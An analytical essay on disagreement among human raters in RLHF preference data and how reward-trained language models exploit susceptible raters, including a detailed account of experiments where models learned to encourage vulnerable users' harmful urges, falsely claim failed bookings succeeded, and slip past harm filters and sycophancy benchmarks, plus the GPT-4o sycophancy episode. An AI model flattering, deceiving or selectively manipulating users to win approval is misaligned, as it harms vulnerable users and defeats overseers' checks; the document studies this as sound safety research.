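Raising $m$ doesn't reduce any of these. If the formula for errors is right, the developer loses nothing by labelling each comparison once, and in the other two cases repeated labels waste money. More comparisons can also cover more subjects and more kinds of reply, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

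Anthropic took a similar approach in 2022 when it collected HH-RLHF. It did not filter raters by how well they agreed with its researchers, and it largely let raters decide what counted as helpful or harmful. It said it hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked and filtered dataset.

When only one rater judges each comparison, the reward model has to do the averaging, across similar comparisons judged by different people. As with any larger set of labels, this removes independent mistakes but not a consistent preference for flattery.

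To see where raters disagree, the developer could use 5,000 of the 50,000 labels to have five raters judge each of 1,000 comparisons. That leaves 46,000 comparisons in total, only 8 per cent fewer than with one rater per comparison.

### A minority with more at stake

The moral case for averaging starts from the possibility that the minority has a good reason to approve. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot, which shows that the kind of average matters. Suppose that 80 per cent of its customers are well off. They rate a reply 7 out of 10 if it leaves out information about the grant for low-income students, and 6 if it includes it. The other 20 per cent need the grant and rate the same replies 2 and 10.

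| Method | With grant information | Without it | Reply favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6.8 | 6.0 | With |
| Median score | 6 | 7 | Without |
| Share of pairwise votes | 20% | 80% | Without |

Averaging scores protects the students who need the grant, because their large gain outweighs everyone else's small loss, but averaging votes doesn't, because votes don't record the size of each gain or loss. A reward model fitted to the votes would score the reply that leaves out the information about 1.4 higher than the reply that includes it.

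Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only which reply each rater chose can always rank replies by their average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons. Averaging votes and averaging scores give the same ranking when raters' individual differences follow the same pattern for every reply. Grant information breaks that condition because it divides raters much more than ordinary advice does. The moral case therefore supports averaging scores rather than the votes that standard RLHF averages.

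But averaging gives the same protection to people who have been fooled. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Suppose the chatbot falsely assures students that their first-choice college will accept them. One student in five believes it and gives the reply 10 points, but gives the honest reply only 2 because it is disappointing. The others recognize the promise as empty and score it one point below the honest reply. These scores match those in the grant example, so averaging would reward the false promise as much as it rewarded the grant information.

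A minority may also approve because it knows something that others don't. Conitzer and colleagues argue that feedback from diverse people reduces the chance of missing something important and will probably make a system fairer and more widely accepted. These are good reasons to ask many kinds of people, but they don't show that a developer should average the answers.

### What the raters are there to do

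Whether a developer should overrule a minority of raters depends partly on why it asked them. Coyne describes three roles for raters and works out what each implies when raters disagree. He divides one of them, supplying evidence, in two because evidence about a fact differs from evidence about a community's views.

| What raters contribute | What to do when they split | How to check or choose them |
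|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgement | Use one verdict and treat disagreement as noise | Compare their answers with the designers' |
| Evidence about a fact | One verdict may be defensible, by Condorcet's reasoning | Look for expertise and agreement |
| Evidence about a community's views | Keep the share on each side | Use a representative sample or people who know the community well |
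| Authority to decide | Settle what is fair, perhaps starting from majority rule | Choose them at random or representatively |

The mean label fits best when the developer wants to know a community's views, because the share of raters on each side is what the developer is trying to measure. It is harder to defend when raters are checking whether a citation exists. If 30 per cent of them believe an invented paper is real, that figure measures only how convincing the citation is.

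Authority has the strictest conditions. In Coyne's view, raters have it only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their judgements, so being hired to rate replies isn't enough. A pool of 40 contractors doesn't obviously qualify, and neither do the users who happen to press a thumbs-up button.

Even then, an average might not be the right rule. Majority rule is easier for the losing side to accept when there are many votes on different issues and everyone wins some of them. But students who need the grant would lose the same vote every time. Coyne says where a majority and a minority want very different things, the evidence and authority roles may both call for weighting by group.

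He mainly recommends splitting the rating task into separate questions and treating each according to the role raters play in it. For the grant reply, people who know the scheme could check its rules, while a representative group of students decides whether the chatbot should mention it. A single overall preference mixes the two questions, so a rater may approve because of a false belief about the rules, a real need for the money, or both.

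### Several acceptable answers

Raters may also disagree because more than one reply is good. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Rewarding only the more popular answer would treat the other as a mistake.

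The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to 107 prompts about local issues. Three people saw each prompt with three replies and marked each reply as acceptable or not. On 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one reply. Choosing a single winner would therefore discard replies that most raters had accepted.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The result could reflect several valid points of view, or just raters who are easily satisfied.

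Choosing a winner also made the first reply look stronger than it was. It won on 57 prompts and the second won on 36, although the second received slightly more acceptances overall (220 to 212). With only three raters, ties are common, and the rule for breaking them can create such a gap.

Asking raters which replies are acceptable has an advantage over making them choose one, because neutral raters can accept both. In the opening example, suppose the nine neutral raters accept both replies and the susceptible rater accepts only the flattering one. The flattering reply then gets ten acceptances and the plain reply gets nine, so averaging would still slightly favour flattery. A developer could remove this advantage by giving the same reward to every reply that most raters accept, and could still reward both answers about Malaysian independence. However, this rule would also reward an exploit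 that fools most raters.

### Telling a fooled rater from a dissenting one

The grant information and the false promise have identical scores, so a developer can't work out from the scores alone which group has been fooled. The developer needs other evidence, such as whether people still approve after learning the relevant facts.

A test could start with comparisons on which raters split. The developer would tell half of the approving raters a relevant fact, such as that the paper cited in the reply doesn't exist. The other half would get an irrelevant fact in the same tone, because some people change their minds whenever someone asks them again. Suppose 60 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second withdraw their approval. About 45 per cent of the approvals would then have depended on the false belief. Students who believed the false promise would have a reason to withdraw,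 but those who need the grant would not.

This test only works when the developer knows what is wrong with the reply. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers missed many errors despite instructions to look for them, so asking raters to check more carefully isn't a substitute for telling them the facts. Whoever selects those facts can also sway the raters, for example by mentioning every weakness of one reply and none of the other's.

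Flattery is a harder case because it may contain no false statement. The developer could tell raters that the model praises everyone who asks a similar question. Some raters would probably lose interest in the praise, but others might still enjoy it. Their preference would be real, and the developer would need a reason other than deception to overrule it.

Asking users again after a delay would help when the facts emerge only later. By then, the student who heard about the grant may have received it, and the one who trusted the promise may have been rejected. But good advice can turn out badly through bad luck. Users who have left also can't answer, and if the model misled more of them than of those who stayed, the remaining answers will make it look better than it is.

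Written reasons take less effort to collect. Chua and colleagues asked for a short justification with every rating, and found that some raters had coherent local, practical or cultural reasons for supporting some of the replies that lost. A reason may describe a need, such as a rater's family being unable to afford the fees, or make a claim the developer can check, such as that the reply cites good research. People don't always know why they prefer something, so their reasons are more useful for deciding which facts to test than as proof.

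A developer could run these tests on a sample of divided comparisons and use the results to adjust the average. Suppose 10 per cent of raters favour flattery, and half of them become neutral once they know the model praises everyone. That would reduce the exploit's reward as much as if 5 per cent of raters had objected to it. The raters who still preferred the praise would keep their full vote.

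## How uneven raters are in crowdsourced preference data

Discounting susceptible raters only works if they differ from everyone else. If all raters lean slightly towards flattery, there is nobody to discount, and the median rater is as biased as the average one. MultiPref is one of the few public datasets that can help settle whether raters differ in this way, because four people judged every pair of replies and the dataset records which of its 227 raters gave each label.

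### A reliable majority and a low tail

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimated a reliability for each MultiPref rater while training a language model on the same labels. Their method assumes that each label is either correct or reversed. Let $p$ be the probability, according to the model in training, that the reply the rater chose is the better one, and let $\eta$ be the rater's current reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

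$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The method weights each label by $w$ in training, then moves the rater's reliability towards the average $w$ of their labels. It repeats both steps with the next batch of data. For a rater who starts with a reliability of 0.9, $w$ is 0.95 if the model gives their chosen reply a 70 per cent chance of being better, and 0.32 if it gives that reply only a 5 per cent chance. A rater whose choices often contradict the model therefore loses reliability.

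Cao and colleagues ran the method on MultiPref with two language models and four starting values between 0.80 and 0.99. Every time, most raters ended up with an estimated reliability close to 1, while a smaller group ended up much lower. A higher starting value moved the main group closer to 1, but the smaller group remained. Using the estimates in training raised one model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for answer length, from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent, and the other's from 28.8 to 31.8 per cent.

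Reliability here means consistency with the preferences the model has learned, which may differ from the true ones. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates reach raters' true reliabilities from any starting value, but only if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. On MultiPref, the main group's scores depended on the starting value, so their exact levels mean little. A rater can also get one of the lowest scores because they have unusual taste or because they reject an exploit the model has learned to favour.

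In a controlled test, the researchers added noise to simulated raters' labels at known rates, and the method's estimates followed those rates closely. The method can therefore find raters who make many errors. The test didn't include raters who were generally accurate but fell for one kind of reply.

Huang and colleagues compared raters' votes with each other instead of with a model in training, and also found that some MultiPref raters scored well below the rest. The raters' average score was 0.646, with most between 0.5 and 0.8 and some below 0.4. The same raters score close to 1 when their votes are compared with a model in training.

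Chance could explain part of the tail, because a score based on a few labels is imprecise. A rater who is right 65 per cent of the time and labels three pairs has a 28 per cent chance of getting at most one right, which would give a score below 0.4. With 30 pairs, the chance of scoring that low is well under 1 per cent.

### People and labels

MultiPref has about 184 labels per rater on average, but each rater's influence on training depends on how many labels they supply. If a tenth of the raters are susceptible to an exploit and everyone else is neutral, the exploit wins 65 per cent of comparisons when the susceptible raters supply 30 per cent of the labels, but only 51 per cent when they supply 2 per cent. The low tail in MultiPref may therefore affect training less than the number of raters in it suggests.

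A few prolific raters can also make a dataset unrepresentative. Suppose 20 of 227 raters supply 80 per cent of the labels, and each rater has a 10 per cent chance of being susceptible. The share of labels from susceptible raters would then typically fall about 5 percentage points above or below 10 per cent, compared with 2 points if everyone labelled equally. A pool of 40 raters who share the work evenly, like InstructGPT's contractors, would also vary by about 5 points. Two developers who recruit from the same population could therefore end up with datasets that differ threefold in how much they reward flattery.

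### Experts and ordinary crowdworkers

Four people judged each MultiPref pair. Two were experts, which *ResponseRank* describes as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and two were ordinary crowdworkers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two groups and found that the two experts judging a pair disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time.

Jha's main analysis uses only the 2,885 pairs, out of 10,461, on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, so that no ties had to be broken. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6 per cent of these pairs. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2 per cent, and in the rest of the disagreements one group called a tie. Jha considers 9.2 per cent a minimum, because pairs on which people agree tend to be easier.

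These differences may have little to do with expertise. Suppose that, among experts and crowdworkers alike, 65 per cent of raters give the most popular verdict on every pair, 20 per cent give another and 15 per cent give the third. Any two raters would then disagree about half the time, as MultiPref's experts did. When two experts agreed with each other and two crowdworkers did too, the experts' verdict would still differ from the crowdworkers' 23 per cent of the time. A fairer test would divide the same four people into two mixed teams, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If the mixed teams disagreed with each other just as often, expertise would not be the reason.

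Better evidence suggests that experts and crowdworkers differ slightly on average. Jha ranked the six language models that wrote the replies, once by the experts' labels and once by the crowdworkers'. The order was the same, but the models' win rates shifted by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. Chance alone would typically shift them by a point or less if all the labels were independent. Jha didn't examine which features of the replies the two groups judged differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether experts resist exploits better.

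### Screening by agreement

Developers have often judged raters by how well they agree with the researchers. When OpenAI recruited contractors for InstructGPT, it looked for about 75 per cent agreement with its researchers on sample comparisons, among other criteria. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the chosen contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. A separate group who hadn't taken the screening test agreed with each other about 77 per cent of the time, so screening didn't produce an obviously more uniform group. Anthropic, which did not filter its raters this way, reported about 63 per cent agreement between its researchers and crowdworkers.

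Jha compares more recent votes, which the creators of MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots, and the experts they had recruited cast in 2023. The comparison covers 246 cases in which each group was unanimous. The two groups gave the same verdict in 69.5 per cent of these cases and picked opposite winners in 8.5 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones because they exclude cases in which either group was divided.

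A rater who disagrees with the researchers may simply have different tastes. *Diverging Preferences* examined disagreements in samples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that over 75 per cent involved factors such as the length or complexity of replies, or an unclear prompt. Errors in the replies contributed to only 14 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases. Screening raters by agreement could therefore select people who share the researchers' tastes and any weaknesses the researchers have.

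### Raters who contradict themselves

Asking a rater the same question twice avoids the problem of differing tastes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in two datasets in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

Some PRISM participants scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which two such scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. One person gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the cases the person had no real opinion, and that in 14 they had formed one on the spot. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled view. Because they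 selected only cases with large differences, these results show that people contradict themselves but not how often.

The study's estimates of how often this happens in PRISM are less convincing. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median participant gave conflicting scores on 56 per cent of the pairs with similar prompts. But the replies in a pair could differ, and a careful rater should score a good reply and a bad one differently even when the question is the same. Only 65 of the 136 conflicts in the main PRISM count involved identical replies. The overall conflict rate also varies, from 20 per cent in the main count to 55 per cent in a robustness check with many more pairs.

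PluriHarms provides a clearer test, with three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to have the same meaning. A person's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Because there are only three pairs, the result depends heavily on whether the wordings in each pair really mean the same thing.

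The researchers also looked for a group of unreliable raters in PluriHarms. For each person and each type of harm, they measured how much the scores varied and divided this by the variation in a random selection of that person's scores. They treated a low ratio as a sign of consistent rating. People's average ratios formed a continuum, with no distinct group of bad raters. Age, education, politics and psychological measures predicted almost none of the differences between people.

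In the researchers' statistical model, lasting differences between raters account for about 11 per cent of the variation that these traits leave unexplained, and differences between types of harm account for about 51 per cent. This suggests that consistency depends more on the type of harm than on the rater. A reliability score averaged over all types could hide a rater's weakness in one of them.

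The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13.2 points lower on average. Filtering them out would therefore make the panel stricter as well as less noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues say that this changes the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their detailed results, from simulated panels of five, list 17 changed verdicts for panels drawn from the more consistent half and 11 for those from the less consistent half.

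The measure itself may create part of this link. A rater who scores every request about self-harm near 100 will look more consistent, and have a higher average, than one who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones.

### Careless raters

Some contradictory answers may come from inattentive raters, although Ghafouri and colleagues say the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model low effort by assuming that a rater judges some comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random. They propose checking raters against their own earlier answers instead of an expert's.

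Asking raters to repeat comparisons could reveal carelessness with less data than checking their answers against an expert's. Suppose careful raters always repeat their verdict but agree with an expert only 70 per cent of the time because their tastes differ. Someone who is careful on 80 per cent of comparisons and guesses on the rest will agree with the expert 66 per cent of the time and with their own earlier answers 82 per cent of the time. Distinguishing this person from a fully careful rater by two standard errors takes about 560 comparisons that the expert has also judged, but only about 18 repeated ones. Real raters are less consistent than this, so the advantage would be smaller.

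Consistency checks don't catch susceptible raters, because someone who picks the flattering reply both times passes. Attention checks have a similar weakness. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study almost always passed them but missed many factual errors in confident replies.

Quick labeling is another possible sign of low effort, and MultiPref records how long each rater spent on a label. But raters can also answer quickly when the choice is obvious, so a developer would need to compare raters on the same pairs before treating a quick answer as careless.

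Some careless raters follow a simple rule rather than choosing at random. A rater who always picks the reply on the left does little harm if the developer randomises the order. But one who saves time by picking the longer or more confident reply is susceptible to exploits such as padding and false certainty whenever they appear.

### Answers from a chatbot

Raters can also save effort by pasting both replies into a chatbot and copying its verdict. The labels would then contain the chatbot's errors, which can be systematic. Jha had three language models judge MultiPref pairs and found that swapping the order of the replies reversed their verdicts on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs. When Jha changed only the format in which one of the models had to answer, 146 of 500 verdicts switched from the first reply to the second, and only 3 switched the other way.

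If several raters copied from the same chatbot, they would tend to make the same mistakes. A method that rewards agreement would then give them high reliability scores.

It is hard to tell from the labels whether raters have used chatbots. All three of Jha's language models agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. We would expect this if some crowdworkers had used chatbots, but there are other explanations. Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but hasn't been able to test this. We therefore can't use the result to estimate how many MultiPref raters copied their answers.

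A developer could get a better estimate by including pairs on which a popular chatbot is known to choose the worse reply. Raters who often chose the worse reply on these pairs, but did well on others of similar difficulty, would be worth checking. Some of them would not have used the chatbot, since the features that mislead it may also mislead people.

### Raters under strain

The same person may also judge differently as working conditions change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that sustained stress leads raters to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and they present a plan for testing this. Most public evidence that such work is stressful comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from comparing chatbot replies.

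If the hypothesis is right, raters should increasingly favour validating replies as they spend more time with distressing material, though checking this would require access to a developer's private records. Models trained on their preferences should also offer more validation when a user is lonely or in crisis, but not when the user asks a neutral factual question. If a model became equally warm on every subject, a general preference for friendliness would be a better explanation.

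Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to test for this pattern in publicly available models. If preference data includes timestamps and rater identities, researchers could also check whether judgements drift during a session or whether many raters change at once. The hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in subject, model and instructions.

If the hypothesis is right, a single score for each rater would not reveal the problem, because the same person could be susceptible at the end of a difficult week but not at the start. The developer would need to compare each rater's labels across periods.

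### Random errors and errors in one direction

Most of the measurements so far concern how often raters make errors or contradict themselves, but the harm from exploits depends on the direction of the errors. If a fifth of all labels were coin flips, a reply that 73 per cent of careful raters prefer would still win 68 per cent of the time, and the 55 per cent preference for flattery would fall to 54 per cent. The developer could recover the lost precision by collecting about 56 per cent more labels. Extra labels don't correct a preference for flattery, because susceptible raters all err in the same direction.

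A common way to model rater quality treats these two kinds of error alike. It multiplies the difference in reward by a single number, $\beta$, for each rater:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(a) - r(b)]\big)$$

A rater with a $\beta$ of zero guesses. A positive $\beta$ makes a rater more likely to pick the better reply on every pair, and a large one makes them pick it almost always. A negative $\beta$ makes them more likely to pick the worse reply on every pair. The formula therefore can't describe someone who judges well until a reply flatters them. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues note the underlying limitation that each rater has a single number, fixed across all contexts.

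Some evidence suggests that people differ in what sways them. *Diverging Preferences* notes that raters as a whole often favour longer replies, but finds that individuals frequently disagree about how much detail they want. Length played a part in 38 per cent of the disagreements it examined in MultiPref and 44 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. Padding would therefore please some raters and annoy others. The experiment with irrelevant neuroscience also suggests that expertise can protect people from an exploit in their own field.

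Other evidence suggests that an exploit can affect most people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, although some may have done so by chance. If an unaffected evaluator was equally likely to make more errors or fewer, training made the output more misleading for about 42 to 80 per cent of evaluators, still far more than a gullible tenth. Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict inconsistency from people's traits, which also counts against there being an easily identified group of weak raters, although inconsistent raters aren't necessarily susceptible to exploits.

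These studies don't show whether the same people fall for an exploit each time, which matters most for any method that treats raters differently. A developer could find out by giving each rater 25 pairs that differ only in flattery, and another 25 a few weeks later. Suppose flattery wins 55 per cent of the time overall. If a tenth of the raters always choose it and the rest guess, raters' scores in the two sessions will correlate at about 0.7. If everyone has the same slight preference, the correlation will be close to zero.

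Results could fall anywhere between these extremes, since susceptibility may vary by degree. The developer could repeat the test with invented citations and false confidence, then check whether the same raters did badly each time. If they did, one score per rater might be enough to reduce the influence of all three exploits. If different raters fell for each exploit, the developer would need a separate score for each one. If scores from the two flattery sessions were unrelated, discounting the raters who did worst in the first session wouldn't reduce the reward for flattery in later labels.

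## Whether a model can find the raters it can fool

Averaging discourages an exploit when the raters who object to it outnumber the ones it fools. This protection weakens if the model can tell the two groups apart, because it can then target the exploit, using it only where the context suggests that the rater is susceptible. That context might be a remark in the conversation or a profile that the chatbot has stored from earlier conversations.

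### How a clue changes the arithmetic

Suppose 2 per cent of users fall for flattery, 10 per cent object to it and the rest are neutral. Flattery then wins 46 per cent of comparisons, and training at strength 10 would cut flattering replies from 1 per cent of all replies to 0.2 per cent.

Now suppose that 80 per cent of susceptible users give a clue, such as a request for reassurance, and only 5 per cent of other users do. Users who give the clue are 6.5 per cent of all users, and about a quarter of them are susceptible. Flattery wins 58 per cent of comparisons in this group, so the same training raises the share of flattering replies from 1 to about 24 per cent. Among everyone else the share falls to 0.1 per cent. Across all users it rises from 1 to 1.7 per cent, which a developer could easily miss.

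If $s$ is the share of susceptible users, $o$ the share of objecting users, and $a$ and $b$ the fractions of each who give the clue, the exploit pays among users who give it whenever

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{o}{s}$$

In the example, the clue is 16 times as common among susceptible users as among objectors, so flattering the users who show it would raise their average approval unless objectors outnumbered susceptible users by 16 to 1 overall. Neutral users reduce the average gain from flattery but don't change that threshold. If the clue were perfect, only susceptible users would show it, and objections from other users would make no difference.

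Targeting also requires a reward that depends on the clue. The reward model usually has no information about who the rater is. But when the conversation reveals something about the rater, a well-fitted reward model learns what similar users approve of, rather than users in general. The same process can teach a model to give beginners simpler explanations, so a developer who blocks it also loses useful personalisation.

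### An experiment with gullible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training teaches a model to target the raters it can fool. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already safety-trained, and placed it in four settings where a harmful reply might win approval. Other language models played the users.

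| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the urge |
| Booking-assistance | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
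| Political-questions | A user's question reveals their politics | Agree, however extreme the view |

In each round of training, the model held a new set of conversations and the simulated users rated them. The researchers then adjusted the model with KTO, using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They stopped when ratings no longer rose.

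At first every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. The model mostly behaved well at the start but learned to give these replies within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

The researchers then made most users in the therapy setting harder to fool. The model could read a stored profile of each user, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll explains that susceptible users approved of replies that validated their behaviour, while the others preferred replies that were compassionate but set boundaries.

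Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while treating everyone else appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the susceptible share fell. At 2 per cent, other users outnumber susceptible ones by 49 to 1. If approval and disapproval are equally strong, encouraging harmful urges in response to a clue raises average approval only if the clue is at least 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. User profiles written to separate the two groups easily provide such a clue.

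Learning from extreme ratings can also give a small group more influence. If a developer uses the best-rated sixteenth of all conversations as good examples, a group with 2 per cent of the conversations could supply up to 32 per cent of those examples. The share would be that high if susceptible users gave the highest ratings, which is plausible for people who have just been given the answer they wanted to hear.

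### How much the model needs to know

A profile that describes someone as gullible makes that person easy to target, so Williams and colleagues tried four other versions of the therapy setting, with equal numbers of susceptible and non-susceptible users.

In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. Susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may make a model more careful, so it tries harmful replies less often. Deleting words like "gullible" from stored profiles would therefore not be enough to prevent targeting, since the model could use anything else that correlates with susceptibility.

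Two versions had no profile. In one, the user's opening message made it fairly clear whether they wanted permission or help, and the model again learned faster than with the original profiles. In the other, the messages were hard to tell apart, and the model had difficulty separating the users after one message but not after two.

In the last version, susceptible and other users began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by the rest of the conversation. It learned to probe users or guess which ones were susceptible, and it often guessed wrong. After training, 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, as were 20 per cent of those with other users.

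Those errors would matter much more in a realistic population. If 2 per cent of users were susceptible and the rates stayed the same, the model would have about 13 harmful conversations with other users for every one with a susceptible user. Most of these conversations would be rated badly, so training would discourage the behaviour unless the model became more selective. The researchers also expect the rates to depend on the mix of users. Their 2 per cent result therefore shows what happens when a profile identifies susceptible users, but not whether a model could find such a small group from conversation alone.

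### Safeguards and tests that missed the problem

Mixing two public safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into each round of training didn't help much. Harmful behaviour remained common even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and they tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

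In the booking setting, filtering changed the exploit from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to talking users out of booking. In one reply Carroll describes, the model warned a user who hoped to attend a film festival that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. The filter missed many of these replies, even though its input showed that the booking tool had failed and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception.

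In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful anyway. It had learned from borderline replies the filter let through, and its own replies became more extreme than those. So even if a developer removes every flagrant example, the remaining ratings can still teach the model flagrant behaviour.

Standard benchmarks were no better at detecting the problem. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Scores often didn't change even when every user in training was susceptible. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model's scores matched those of the starting model. Adding safety data improved the scores of a model that was still harmful in the therapy setting.

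We should expect this from targeting, because the benchmark questions don't come with a gullible user's profile. Testing on a random sample of real users wouldn't help much either. If 2 per cent of users were susceptible, and a model harmed all of them and nobody else, a sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 20 harmful ones. A more sensitive test would repeat a request with different profiles and look for changes in the advice that the profiles don't justify.

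Reading the model's reasoning can help, but the reasoning may be misleading. The researchers asked a model trained with 10 per cent susceptible users to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. It often planned to manipulate or deceive the user for their supposed benefit, but rarely stated an openly harmful motive.

An audience member at Carroll's talk asked whether a developer could train a model to identify susceptible users and exclude them from training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, since the trained model could sometimes explain which traits made a user susceptible. Excluding these users' ratings would remove the incentive to exploit them, but the model would also stop learning from the good advice they valued. It might be better to have someone else rate the replies they receive.

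### Simulated users and paid raters

The experiment's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. The booking tool always failed, and harmful actions in the advice setting led to better ratings later, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if a small fraction of real users behave like the simulated ones, because a small fraction was enough to produce the results.

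That is a good answer to the objection that most people would never approve of such replies, but it doesn't show that real profiles separate susceptible users from others as clearly as the simulated ones did. A real person may want validation on a bad evening and honest advice the next morning. Their profile would then be a poor guide to which one they want, although the model might still infer their mood from their latest message.

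Paid raters are harder to target. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it gains only from exploits that work on average across annotators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured the effect of exploits of this kind on real evaluators. The earlier formulas for averaging therefore apply to most paid rating, while training on users' approval requires the formula in which the model has a clue about the rater.

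The division isn't absolute, because some paid raters write their own prompts. When Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, crowdworkers talked to the models and rated the replies. Williams and colleagues note that such conversations can reveal enough about a rater for a model to adapt its exploits to that person. Assigning prompts by subject may also reveal something about the raters. If accountants rate the tax questions and nurses rate the medical ones, a model could learn a different exploit for each subject without knowing anything about the individual raters.

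### People who rate replies to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, which is another reason to worry about such raters. Someone who writes a prompt based on a misconception believes it, while a stranger who rates the reply may not.

To see how large the difference could be, suppose 10 per cent of people believe a certain myth. Given one reply that agrees with the myth and another that corrects it, believers choose the first 80 per cent of the time, and everyone else chooses it 20 per cent of the time.

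| Who rates replies to a prompt that states the myth | Agreement wins | Reward gap in favour of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 26% | −1.05 |
| The people who wrote the prompts | 80% | 1.39 |

Training would favour the correction if raters were chosen at random, but it would favour the myth if the prompts' authors did the rating, even though the population's beliefs are the same in both cases. The model needs no stored profile of the rater, because the rater has stated the belief in the prompt.

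Balancing the data between two sides of a dispute wouldn't solve this. Shapira and colleagues explain that the bias depends on the prompt, so raters can reward agreement with opposite views on the same question. The reward model would then learn to favor agreement with the user, whatever the user's view.

A developer could test the conjecture by asking the author of each prompt and a stranger to compare the same two replies. Ideally, some of the strangers would share the author's belief. If those strangers favoured agreement as often as the authors did, shared belief would explain the bias. If only the authors favoured it, the cause would more likely be a dislike of being corrected. Authors also know better than strangers what they were asking for, so the test should include prompts with no false belief, to measure how much the two groups differ even without one.

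### What the GPT-4o episode shows about targeting

ChatGPT users rate replies to their own prompts. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT carry information from one conversation to another. Targeting could arise under these conditions.

OpenAI gives memory a smaller role in GPT-4o's sycophancy than thumbs ratings. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the company's account, OpenAI noted that memory can increase sycophancy but doesn't do so consistently. Any such increase could mean that the model picked up on what particular users liked, or just that a model with more information about someone has more to agree with.

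OpenAI's account doesn't show that a minority of users caused the problem. The company's trial with users before launch relied on aggregate measures, including thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A small improvement for everyone and a large one for a few can raise an aggregate by the same amount. If average approval had risen by 2 percentage points, for example, every user might have become slightly more likely to approve, or 2 per cent of users might have gone from never approving to always approving.

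The public reaction to the update is some evidence that the model did not target its flattery precisely. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained the model had become overly obsequious. A model that flattered only the people who enjoyed it would have drawn few complaints. The updated model seems to have often flattered users who disliked flattery too, as one would expect from an exploit that works on average.

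According to the same article, OpenAI had told its testers to focus on tone and style and had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. Positive results from users then outweighed the testers' doubts. To find out whether a minority of users mattered, OpenAI would have to compare individual users' ratings before and after the update and check whether the change was larger for people who had memory turned on.

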